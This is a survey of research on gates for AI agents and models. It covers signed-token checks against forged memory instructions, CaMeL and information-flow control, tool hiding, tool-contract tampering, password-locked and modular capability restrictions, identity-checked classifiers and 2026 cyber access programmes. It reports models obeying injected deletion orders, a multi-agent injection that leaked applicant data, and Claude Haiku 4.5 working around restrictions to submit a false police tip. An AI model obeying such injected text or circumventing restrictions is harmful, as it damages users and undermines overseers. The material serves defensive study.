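*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested what an external check does when the model has already been fooled. The models acted as file-management assistants with a tool that deletes files, and their memory contained a forged note with an instruction to use it. Separate software ran the tool only if it had a valid signed token for the deletion.

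The note misled three of the four models almost every time. GPT-4.1 mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.1 did so in all of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The software blocked all of these attempts. When there was a valid token, at least 97.5% of the three models' deletions went through.

Leong first published the work in August 2026 and issued a corrected version in October, withdrawing several of the original headline claims. In the corrected version, Leong notes that the perfect score of zero does not measure how hard the gate would be to defeat, because software that rejects every request without a token will reject every such request in a test. The useful part of the result is that the outcome was the same for a model that always asked and for one that never did.

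The corrected version adds a harder test of 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the software really deleted files from a folder tree. In 750 trials, the software rejected forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned messages before any model read them. In other trials, it held a token that allowed deletions only inside one folder. The models made 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder, and none succeeded.

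In 34 of those attempts, the file's path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it. The software followed each path to its real destination and blocked all 34. A simpler check, which Leong ran for comparison, examined only the text of the path and would have allowed all of them. The theorem assumes that the checker works correctly, and a small flaw like this can break that assumption.

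The gate gave no protection inside the permitted folder. In 42 trials, a properly signed message with malicious content requested a deletion there, and 31 of the deletions went ahead. As with the £4,000 invoice, the signature shows who sent the message but not whether the request is a good idea. The company can limit the damage by making permissions narrow, with a small folder or a low payment limit.

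### A rule in a prompt and an enforced gate

A company could instead write "never delete files" in the system prompt. Leong also tested this, with prompts that gave the model read-only access and prohibited deletion. Across 15 models and 7,500 trials, the models still requested the deletion 1.76% of the time. The prompt clearly helps, but at that rate a thousand attacks would produce about 18 forbidden requests.

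The rate is also unstable. In another of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forged message full of urgent "override" language, but it obeyed a calm request for routine maintenance in 84% of trials. GPT-4.1 requested the deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 16 of 74 on another, with the same kind of prompt. A customer doesn't choose the configuration and may not notice when it changes.

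On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described failures outside any such experiment, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and use by its own staff, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

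Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the model that never attempted the forbidden deletion in Leong's experiment, so its good behaviour there did not guarantee the same elsewhere.

Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is a blunt but enforced gate, because a model without a connection cannot submit a form however it interprets its instructions. A more selective gate could let a model read web pages but block it from submitting forms except on approved sites. If every route to the web went through this gate, it would have stopped the false tip, whether a misunderstanding or an unlucky draw had caused it. In Leong's folder test, three requests named a code-running tool that the gate did not cover. Nothing ran because the test system had no such tool, but a real system might have one.

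In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) test a compromise between a prompt and a gate. They turn a company's written procedures into a program and show the model only the step it has reached. The software logs any departure from the procedure but blocks nothing. On 125 simulated bank tasks, this method raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 70.4% to 92.8%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 60.8% to 48.8% because weaker models could not reliably keep track of the steps.

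Yu and colleagues decided against blocking because customers change their minds in conversation and evidence can arrive in several valid orders, so a strict gate would sometimes permanently stop a correct action. Their choice is reasonable for a help desk, but the case for it is weaker for payments, where a clerk can handle a wrongly denied request and the payment arrives a day late. A company can also combine guidance to reduce the number of bad proposals with a gate to stop those that break a rule.

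### Keeping track of where information came from

The payment rule checks the account and the amount, but some harmful requests have valid parameters. Suppose the company lets the assistant email questions to suppliers. A forged invoice might cause the model to include other suppliers' bank details in its email. The address is on the approved list and the message is ordinary text, so a rule that checks addresses and formats would allow it.

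Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a label to every piece of information and every destination. Bhattarai and Vu use ordered labels, such as untrusted, internal and confidential. If $\ell(x)$ is the label of some information and $\ell(y)$ that of a destination, the software allows the transfer only if

$$\ell(x) \sqsubseteq \ell(y)$$

which means that the destination's label is at least as high as the information's. Text that combines several sources takes the highest of their labels. An email to an outsider has the lowest label, so confidential bank details cannot go into it unless someone lowers their label in a separate, logged step.

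Language models make this hard because a model blends everything it reads, and nobody can reliably tell which source a given sentence came from. The cautious solution is to give the model's output the highest label of anything it has read. But then an assistant that has opened one confidential file can't email anyone outside the company for the rest of the task.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of the blending by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request, but never the invoice or any other outside material, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the outside material but cannot use tools. For the request "pay invoice 4417 if it matches the order", the program might be:

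```python
order = get_purchase_order(4417)
invoice = read_invoice(4417)
amount = extract("total due", invoice)   # quarantined model
if amount == order.total:
    pay(4417, order.account, amount)
else:
    hold(4417)
```

A program called an interpreter runs this code. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A sentence in the invoice such as "send the money to this account instead" can't change the account, because the code takes the account from the purchase order. The sentence could at most make the quarantined model report the wrong total, and the code would then hold the invoice unless that total matched the order.

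*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs, but they cannot add a step to it. An attacker may still push the system towards a branch that exists for another purpose. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In the example, it could at worst delay a genuine payment or release one that matches its order. A plan with many branches gives an attacker more opportunities for branch steering.

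Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen need plans with many branches, because the planner has to allow for screens it will never see. Foerster and colleagues found that these plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for office tasks with well-defined tools. Policies are also harder to write for clicks, since the same click can close a window or delete a file.

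CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never obeyed the instruction, but it included text from the database in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

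Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and blocking any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without any protection, but they warn that it might not resist attackers who adapt to it.

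### What the protection costs in completed tasks

These designs can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL on each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points. They had set no security policies, so no rule blocked any action, and the losses came from dividing the work between two models.

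*SPA* (2026) describes a system that makes a plan and then checks how information would flow through it. Its strict flow checks lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The software rejected about half of the plans, typically because they passed untrusted output from one tool to another that required trusted input. The checks also stopped the four attacks, out of 949, that had succeeded without them.

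The payment program above has the same flaw. It pays `amount`, which comes from an untrusted invoice, so a strict policy would reject every payment. The programmer can fix this by paying `order.total` instead, since the two numbers have to match anyway. Better plans may therefore recover some of the lost tasks. For a task such as "pay whatever the electricity bill says", the amount exists only in the untrusted document, so a person or another trusted source has to confirm it.

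Other designs reduce the loss by letting the agent continue after an action is blocked. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured a loss of 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. *APPA* (2026) offers the agent permitted ways to continue. On workflows with planted attacks, its agents completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36% to 45% for a version of FIDES, an earlier design for information-flow control. Without the protection, agents completed at least 90% of tasks, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded.

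| Design | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 21.6 points lower on average; 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| CaMeL for agents that use a screen (Foerster and colleagues) | Frontier models keep up to 57% of their performance |
| Flow checks on plans (*SPA*) | From 53.0% to 29.0% |
| Policy checks with simulated approval (*Bounded Agents*) | 8.6 points lower |
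| Flow control with recovery (*APPA*) | 69–77% completed safely, against 36–45% for FIDES |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the table cannot show which design is best. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, because a stronger model writes better plans for data it hasn't seen. In an analysis that uses no language model, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduces the loss. Splitting the work among more agents keeps labels from spreading as far, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

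The payment company probably doesn't need most of this, because its assistant has three actions and only one of them sends anything outside the company. Information-flow control is more useful when an agent can both read private files and write to outsiders.

### Hiding a tool until it is needed

A Command Gate lets the model request anything on its list, then denies some of the requests. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which aims to prevent such requests by hiding a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. For example, an assistant that only has to summarise an invoice never gets a payment tool, so it can't carry out a forged instruction to pay.

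RACG relies on a description of each tool, called its contract. The contract lists what must be true before the tool can run, what becomes true afterwards, how risky the tool is, and what authorisation it requires. Planning software uses the contracts to look for a route from the current situation to the goal. It gives each possible route $\pi$ a score and picks the lowest:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} c_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in \pi} r_t$$

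Here $c_t$ is the cost of tool $t$, which is 1 in the tests, and $r_t$ is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the risk counts. If $\lambda$ is 2, a single step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and a four-step route through low-risk tools scores 4, so the planner picks the longer route.

The software then takes the tools that could come next on the chosen route, $F$, and shows the model only

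$$V = \{\,t \in F : t \text{ is low-risk, or } \alpha_t \subseteq s\,\}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the authorisation that tool $t$ requires and $s$ is the set of facts established so far. A payment tool might require the fact "payment confirmed", which only a confirmation step can establish. If no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the tool stays hidden and the software asks for a person's help.

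A low $\lambda$ makes the system less useful but no less safe. At 0.5, the high-risk step scores only 3, so it ranks ahead of the four-step route. The software then hides the tool because nobody has authorised it, and the task fails. In the tests, task success was 89% at this setting and 100% with a $\lambda$ of 2.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested seven models, each with 240 attempts to make it use a risky tool. When the software chose tools only by whether the task needed them, every model made the risky call in 25% of trials. With RACG, none did. The 25% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because they had built a risky shortcut into that share of the tasks. In a simulation with an agent that obeys any injected instruction, the attack again succeeded 25% of the time when they let the attacker's text establish the authorisation. The protection therefore depends on preventing the attacker from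 establishing authorisation, just as the payment rule depends on the clerk's signing key.

A follow-up paper by the same two authors, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026), examines what happens if the contracts are false. The attacker tampers with a tool's description rather than trying to persuade the model, which is a realistic worry where a company installs tools from outside suppliers. Labelling a dangerous tool as low-risk worked in at most a quarter of cases, because the planner still had no reason to include it in the plan. Falsifying both what the tool needs and what it achieves worked for all eight high-risk tools tested, because the tool then looked like the quickest way to finish the task.

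Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It accepts contracts only from trusted signers, compares each contract with a trusted reference copy, and discards any result of running a tool that the contract does not declare. They tried all 256 combinations of tampering in their attack model against the high-risk tools. Every version with fewer than three checks let at least one combination through, but the version with all three blocked every combination. The search also exposed a gap in an earlier version.

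ContractGuard acknowledges that its defence depends on the reference copy, and that an attacker who can alter that copy defeats the whole defence. The payment gate similarly depends on its list of approved accounts. A fraudster who persuades a clerk to add an account to the list can collect up to £5,000 per invoice even if the gate works correctly, so changes to the list need a gate of their own, such as a second clerk's signature.

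ContractGuard's last check also comes after the tool has run. It can stop an undeclared result from unlocking further tools, but it cannot unsend an email or reverse a bank transfer. The decisive check on an irreversible action has to come before the action.

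## Gates on capabilities: restricting what each user can draw from a model

The gate in front of the bank works because the model's text does nothing until other software acts on it. But sometimes the text itself is dangerous. Suppose the payment company's security team hears of a flaw in the software behind its website and asks a model for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The team wants to try it on the company's own server to find out how urgent the repair is. A thief who makes the same request gets the same program, and can then use it without any tool call that the gate could block.

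If a model refused everyone, the security team could not run its test, so the gate has to allow the capability for some users and block it for others. Developers can put the gate in the prompt, the model's weights, or the service that runs the model.

### A password in the prompt

A developer can train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this to study whether safety testers would notice an ability that a model does not normally show. They collected good answers from a strong model and poor ones from a weak model, then trained a capable model to give both:

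$$\text{target}(x) = \begin{cases}\text{strong answer} & \text{if the password surrounds } x\\ \text{weak answer} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one coding test, researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to write programs as bad as those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the same method to lock the ability to do mathematics, answer multiple-choice questions and criticize faulty code. The lock changes what the model does by default but leaves the ability in the weights, so later training can remove the lock even if the person doing the training does not know the password.

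Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, designed a similar lock for real use. Their key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt. They train the model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject. If a question is on a restricted subject and the key is present, the model should prefer a detailed answer to a refusal. Without the key, it should prefer the refusal. On unrestricted subjects it should always prefer the detailed answer. For a prompt $x$, with or without the key, training reduces

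$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{f(y_w\mid x)}{f_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{f(y_l\mid x)}{f_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model in training, $f_0$ is a copy from before training, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. The loss never reaches zero because the rejected answer always keeps some probability, so the model can still give a restricted answer to someone without the key.

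The published results suggest that this happens fairly often. The restricted subject was medicine in one test and, in another, a set of fictional authors whose biographies the model had memorised. With Llama 3 as the base model, 99.67% of the detailed answers in the medical test and 98.88% in the authors test were ones the model was supposed to give. These figures make the lock look more effective than it was, because the model should have answered most of the questions in each test. They imply that it answered about 0.5% of the medical questions it should have refused, and about 11% of those about the restricted authors. For Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, the figure for the restricted authors works out at about 17%.

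Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys, and the model refused every time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token keys, so guessing would be hopeless if the model accepted only the exact key. Ordinary password software guarantees exact matching, but this model learned it from examples, which gives no such guarantee. By the rule of three, 30 refusals in 30 tries show only, with 95% confidence, that at most about one random key in ten works.

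The design also has one fixed key and two levels of access. If an employee with the key leaves the company, the developer has to retrain the model to lock that person out.

### Removable modules

A more reliable way to keep a capability from a user is to give them a model that never learned it. For example, the developer can remove all virology papers from the training data and serve the resulting model to anyone without a reason to ask about virology. But each combination of permitted subjects needs its own model, and training even one leading model is extremely expensive.

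Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, approximate this with a single training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), starts from the large block of artificial neurons in each layer of a language model. Beside this core block $E_1$, it adds a small module $E_i$ for each restricted subject. For an input $h_{\text{in}}$, the layer computes

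$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

The training software uses labels on the data to decide which parts of the model to update. When it processes virology papers, it turns on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, so specialised knowledge collects in the module. When it processes general text, it always updates the core and sometimes turns on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without one. After training, if a user does not have permission for virology, the provider can turn off that module by setting its $m_i$ to zero.

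Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. A model that predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training has a ratio of 0.6 on that subject. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for restricted ones. In a test on children's stories with four restricted topics, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept, almost the same as separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic with its module off, GRAM had a ratio of 0.61, against 0.65 for the filtered models. The filtered models' ratio was well above 0, even though they had never seen a story on the topic, because much of what they learned from other stories carried over.

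The same thing could happen with a dangerous subject. A model without its virology module can still use the biology and chemistry from the rest of its training data. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible if restricted and permitted abilities overlap too much.

They also trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to matching separate filtered models, with a fifth of their training compute. Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, which gives 16 possible sets of permissions. The removed subjects were about as hard to restore with limited further training as they were in the filtered models.

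GRAM did better than filtering when half the data had no labels. Its average ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treats unlabelled virology papers as general text and so lets the model learn from them. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. Handling missing labels well matters in practice because nobody can label an internet-sized collection of text perfectly.

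The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models. The team measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. The team also does not know how the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would affect the separation.

With GRAM, ordinary software can use a user's verified identity to decide which modules to turn on, so the decision can be as exact as the £5,000 limit. But the provider has to measure how much the user can still get from the model with a module off.

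### Many settings for one model

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes capability-gated deployment, which starts from a finished model instead. The model has a set of internal controls, each with several levels, and a configuration assigns a level to every control. The provider chooses a configuration for each principal (a user or an account), and the software applies it whenever that principal sends a request.

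In their main test, on Qwen3-1.7B, they put a control on each of 84 large tables of numbers in the model's weights. They rewrite each table as a sum of components in a fixed order and retrain the model so that it still works when the later components are missing. Setting a control lower keeps fewer components. Ten levels per control give 10<sup>84</sup> configurations, so software searches for ones that reduce the model's score on a restricted subject without doing much damage elsewhere. The whole process took about 45 hours of computing on single chips.

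The configurations form what mathematicians call a lattice. One configuration is below another if none of its levels is higher and at least one is lower. Any two have a meet, which takes the lower level on each control, and a join, which takes the higher. Suppose a simplified model has three controls with levels up to 10:

| Configuration | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts biology | 4 | 10 | 10 |
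| Restricts chemistry | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Meet of the two | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Join of the two | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A user under both restrictions gets the meet. The join matters when two users share their answers, since each can ask the questions that the other's configuration restricts. In the example, the join is the full model. Several joins in the real test were also the full model, because the configurations for different subjects used different controls. A provider worried about users working together therefore has to test the join as well as each user's configuration.

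#### Removed or merely masked

A model can score low on a restricted subject and still have the knowledge, because it may work out the right answer internally and then give a different one. Vanagas and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which should fall to about 25%, the level of guessing among four options. They also measure how accurately a probe can read the right answer from the model's internal activity just before it responds.

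If the answers and the probe both become less accurate, the configuration has removed the knowledge, at least as far as the probe can detect. If only the answers get worse, it has masked the knowledge. In a comparison case built to show pure masking, the full model chose an answer and the letters A to D were then shuffled. The answers became useless, but the probe worked as well as before.

They tested questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Before measuring anything, they divided the questions into halves, used one half to search for configurations, and looked at the other only once, at the end:

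| Subject | Fall in accuracy on the search half | Fall on the held-out half | Held-out accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 65.1% to 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 47.8% to 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points (a rise) | 41.6% to 42.6% |

The effect shrinks on new questions because the search compares many configurations and keeps one that scored well, partly through luck with the questions it used. The held-out half has only 204 chemistry questions, so the remaining fall of 5.3 points amounts to about 11 answers.

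The chemistry configuration's apparent masking also fell, from 53% of the shuffled letters' masking on the search half to 7% on the held-out half. The held-out figures for biology and cybersecurity were 13% and −5%. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their configurations remove knowledge rather than mask it. That is a fair reading of the small part of the knowledge that disappeared, although the chemistry probe read even the full model's answers poorly. Most of the knowledge remains, and the restricted model still answers 61.3% of the biology questions correctly. It would count as separated from biology only under a rule that allowed a score 36 points above guessing.

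This method can be used to build and test gates, but it has not yet produced one that a provider could rely on. Any developer who searches for a good gate should still test it on held-out questions, because without them the chemistry result would have looked three times as good as it was.

#### Why restrictions add up but usefulness does not

If lowering a level never raises the model's accuracy on a restricted subject, then for two configurations $c$ and $c'$, with $c \wedge c'$ as their meet,

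$$\text{acc}(c \wedge c') \le \min\{\text{acc}(c),\ \text{acc}(c')\}$$

Adding a second restriction would then never weaken the first. The condition does not strictly hold. When Vanagas and colleagues lowered one control at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. But on the held-out questions, no meet's accuracy exceeded that of either configuration alone by more than 2.4 points, and none of these rises was statistically significant. On average, the meets strengthened the restrictions. For example, combining the biology and chemistry configurations increased the fall in biology accuracy from 3.8 points to 6.8.

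The model's usefulness has no such protection when configurations are combined. Suppose the model answers a history question correctly because the right option scores 3 points above the next best, and two configurations each lower this lead by 2 points. Either one alone leaves a lead of 1 point, so the answer is still right, but together they lower the lead by 4 points and the answer is wrong. If the right option had the same lead on every history question, neither configuration would do any harm alone, but the two together would make every answer wrong. Therefore, no formula based only on the harm each configuration does separately can bound the harm they do together.

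This also happened in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. None of its three configurations alone changed the score on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but combining all three lowered it by 17.1 points. In Qwen, combining the three configurations also made the model 37% worse at predicting ordinary text, by a standard measure, exceeding the team's 10% limit. A provider would have to test every combination of restrictions that it gives to a user.

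Vanagas and colleagues assume that users can only send requests and read answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights could turn the controls back up or retrain the model.

### A key for weights that anyone can download

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, try to build a gate that still works after the developer publishes the weights. In their tiered language models, the key is a list of swaps between layers. Some swaps exchange groups of neurons, and others exchange attention heads, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. Together they move about 5% of the model's weights. The weights run as published give the public model, but a user who has the key can make the swaps first and get a private model with extra abilities.

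Shuffling a finished model's weights would ruin it, so the developer trains the model in both arrangements from the start. Training updates the movable 5% of the weights using only the private arrangement, and the other 95% using both. The public model therefore learns to rely little on the movable weights. The developer then trains those weights on private material, in the private arrangement, and penalises any change in the public model's predictions.

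In tests on models with 180 and 650 million parameters, the private version learned Spanish while the public version showed no improvement in it. In another test, the private version memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, and the public version could not recall any. Running the private arrangement on every twentieth training step added only about 5% to the computation. The key for the larger model is about 13 kilobytes, so it is easy to send to an authorised user.

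El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the lock. Training the public model further on half the biographies did not reveal any of the others. Applying a random subset of the key's swaps recovered almost nothing until the subset exceeded 90% of them. These results are better than those for passwords in the prompt, but they come from only three kinds of attack on small models. Private training also leaves traces that partly reveal which numbers are movable, though not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof and warn that determined attackers might find better ways to search for the key.

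Even a perfect lock would protect only what the developer put behind it. Someone who has the weights and enough material on a dangerous subject can teach the public model that subject directly. In the attack with half the biographies, the public model learned those biographies as quickly as a model that had never had a lock. And if the key leaks, the developer cannot recall it or the weights that people have already downloaded.

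### Classifiers combined with verified identity

Most commercial gates leave the capability in the model and control which answers reach the user. A harm classifier can screen each answer, but the text often doesn't show whether the answer will do harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who has split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Users can also falsely claim to be researchers.

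Wybitul proposes to get the missing context from somewhere the user cannot easily fake. A classifier assigns each answer $y$ to a set of risk categories $R(y)$, such as advanced virology. Separate software looks up $V(u)$, the categories for which user $u$ has shown suitable credentials. The system releases the answer only if

$$R(y) \subseteq V(u)$$

which means that the user has permission for every category the answer falls into. An everyday answer falls into no category, so anyone can have it. The payment company's security team could get its exploit after proving who it works for, while an anonymous thief could not. Clearly harmful requests would still get a refusal whoever made them.

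A first version might have one restricted level, covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. To access it, users would need an email address from a recognised institution and confirmation from its representative. When the classifier was confident that an answer was restricted, the system would refuse and explain which credentials the user lacked. In borderline cases, it would let the answer continue and log it for review. This would spare honest users some frustration, but it would also let through restricted answers that the classifier was unsure about.

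An auditor can check the credential lookup, which is ordinary software, but the classifier is a learned model. If it wrongly assigns a dangerous answer to no category, that answer goes to everyone. Wybitul notes that a small, fast classifier may miss things that a more capable model can express. The paper suggests training specialised modules much like GRAM's, except that the model itself would activate them whenever it needed their knowledge. Activating the virology module would then trigger the identity check. Nobody had tested this when Wybitul proposed it, and it would fail if the model answered from knowledge stored elsewhere in its weights.

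### Missed and false alarms at scale

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 10,000, seek restricted help that the user should not have. The table shows what would happen at three settings of a classifier, with detection and false-alarm rates that are assumptions for illustration:

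| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 99.9% | 2% | 1 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Medium | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Narrow | 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 10,000 | 8.7% |

If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are dangerous, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, the last column is

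$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is this small, most alarms are false unless $f is also tiny. At the medium setting, the classifier correctly classifies 99% of dangerous requests and 99.5% of harmless ones, yet 98 of every 100 people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

The developer also has to weigh missing dangerous requests against blocking harmless ones. Going from the medium setting to the broad one stops nine more dangerous requests a day and blocks 150,000 more harmless ones. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if the restricted help could contribute to a biological weapon. Anthropic began with a very broad biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses.

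A gate can redirect a sensitive request to another model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, HLTH (2026), a health-industry news site, reported that Anthropic redirected certain sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Better classifiers reduce both kinds of error, but false alarms can also fall because the rules change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company had decided to let the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits. A 60% cut at the medium setting would leave 20,000 false alarms a day, and about 95% of all alarms would still be false.

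The figure of ten missed requests a day is based on each person asking once. If attempts were independent, a user who kept trying at the medium setting would succeed about once in a hundred attempts, setting off 99 alarms on average before the first success. An honest user who sends 50 requests a day would set off one alarm every four days. A provider that counts alarms for each account can usually spot the persistent user long before an attempt succeeds, unless the user spreads the attempts over many accounts. This is one reason to keep records and make accounts hard to obtain.

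Verifying users also removes many false alarms. If security professionals account for 30,000 of the 50,000 false alarms and the provider relaxes the classifier for them, only 20,000 remain. But if 20,000 accounts have this relaxed access and a thief or dishonest employee controls 1 in 1,000 of them, twenty people can get restricted answers even when the classifier makes no mistakes.

### The access programmes of 2026

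All three leading American developers now run programmes that give vetted users more help with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has the most detailed public rules. It relaxes the safeguards on the company's models to a degree that depends on the user's tier:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software; confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
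| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks; writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

The payment company would need Red Team Access to have a model write its exploit. It would have to give its legal name, address and registration number, document its security programme, and show its testers' qualifications, for example with professional certificates. It would also have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Individuals, who can apply only for Defense Access, need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

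Parts of the programme are fail-closed, meaning they withhold access when a requirement is not met. If a company that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its maximum number of users, all its workspaces lose the special access until the company is back within the limit. A workspace also stays inactive until it meets the security requirements. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived passwords for software, which a thief could copy and reuse.

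The decision to admit an organisation relies more on judgement. Anthropic can reject an organisation that meets the listed criteria, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the company also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but two reviewers could weigh them differently, so this part of the trigger does not meet the condition that an auditor could apply the written rule and reach the same decision.

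Verification confirms who a user is, but a genuine tester could still turn an exploit on a system that nobody has authorised them to attack. Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations in the programme are exempt from data retention, so Anthropic gives up much of its ability to investigate their use later.

OpenAI launched a similar programme as a pilot in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). In April, it added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a separate model trained for additional security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

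OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the general release helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but blocked users from creating exploits. Full access went to a small group that included the US government and some companies in the Trusted Access programme. Fortune reported that OpenAI declined to name these organisations.

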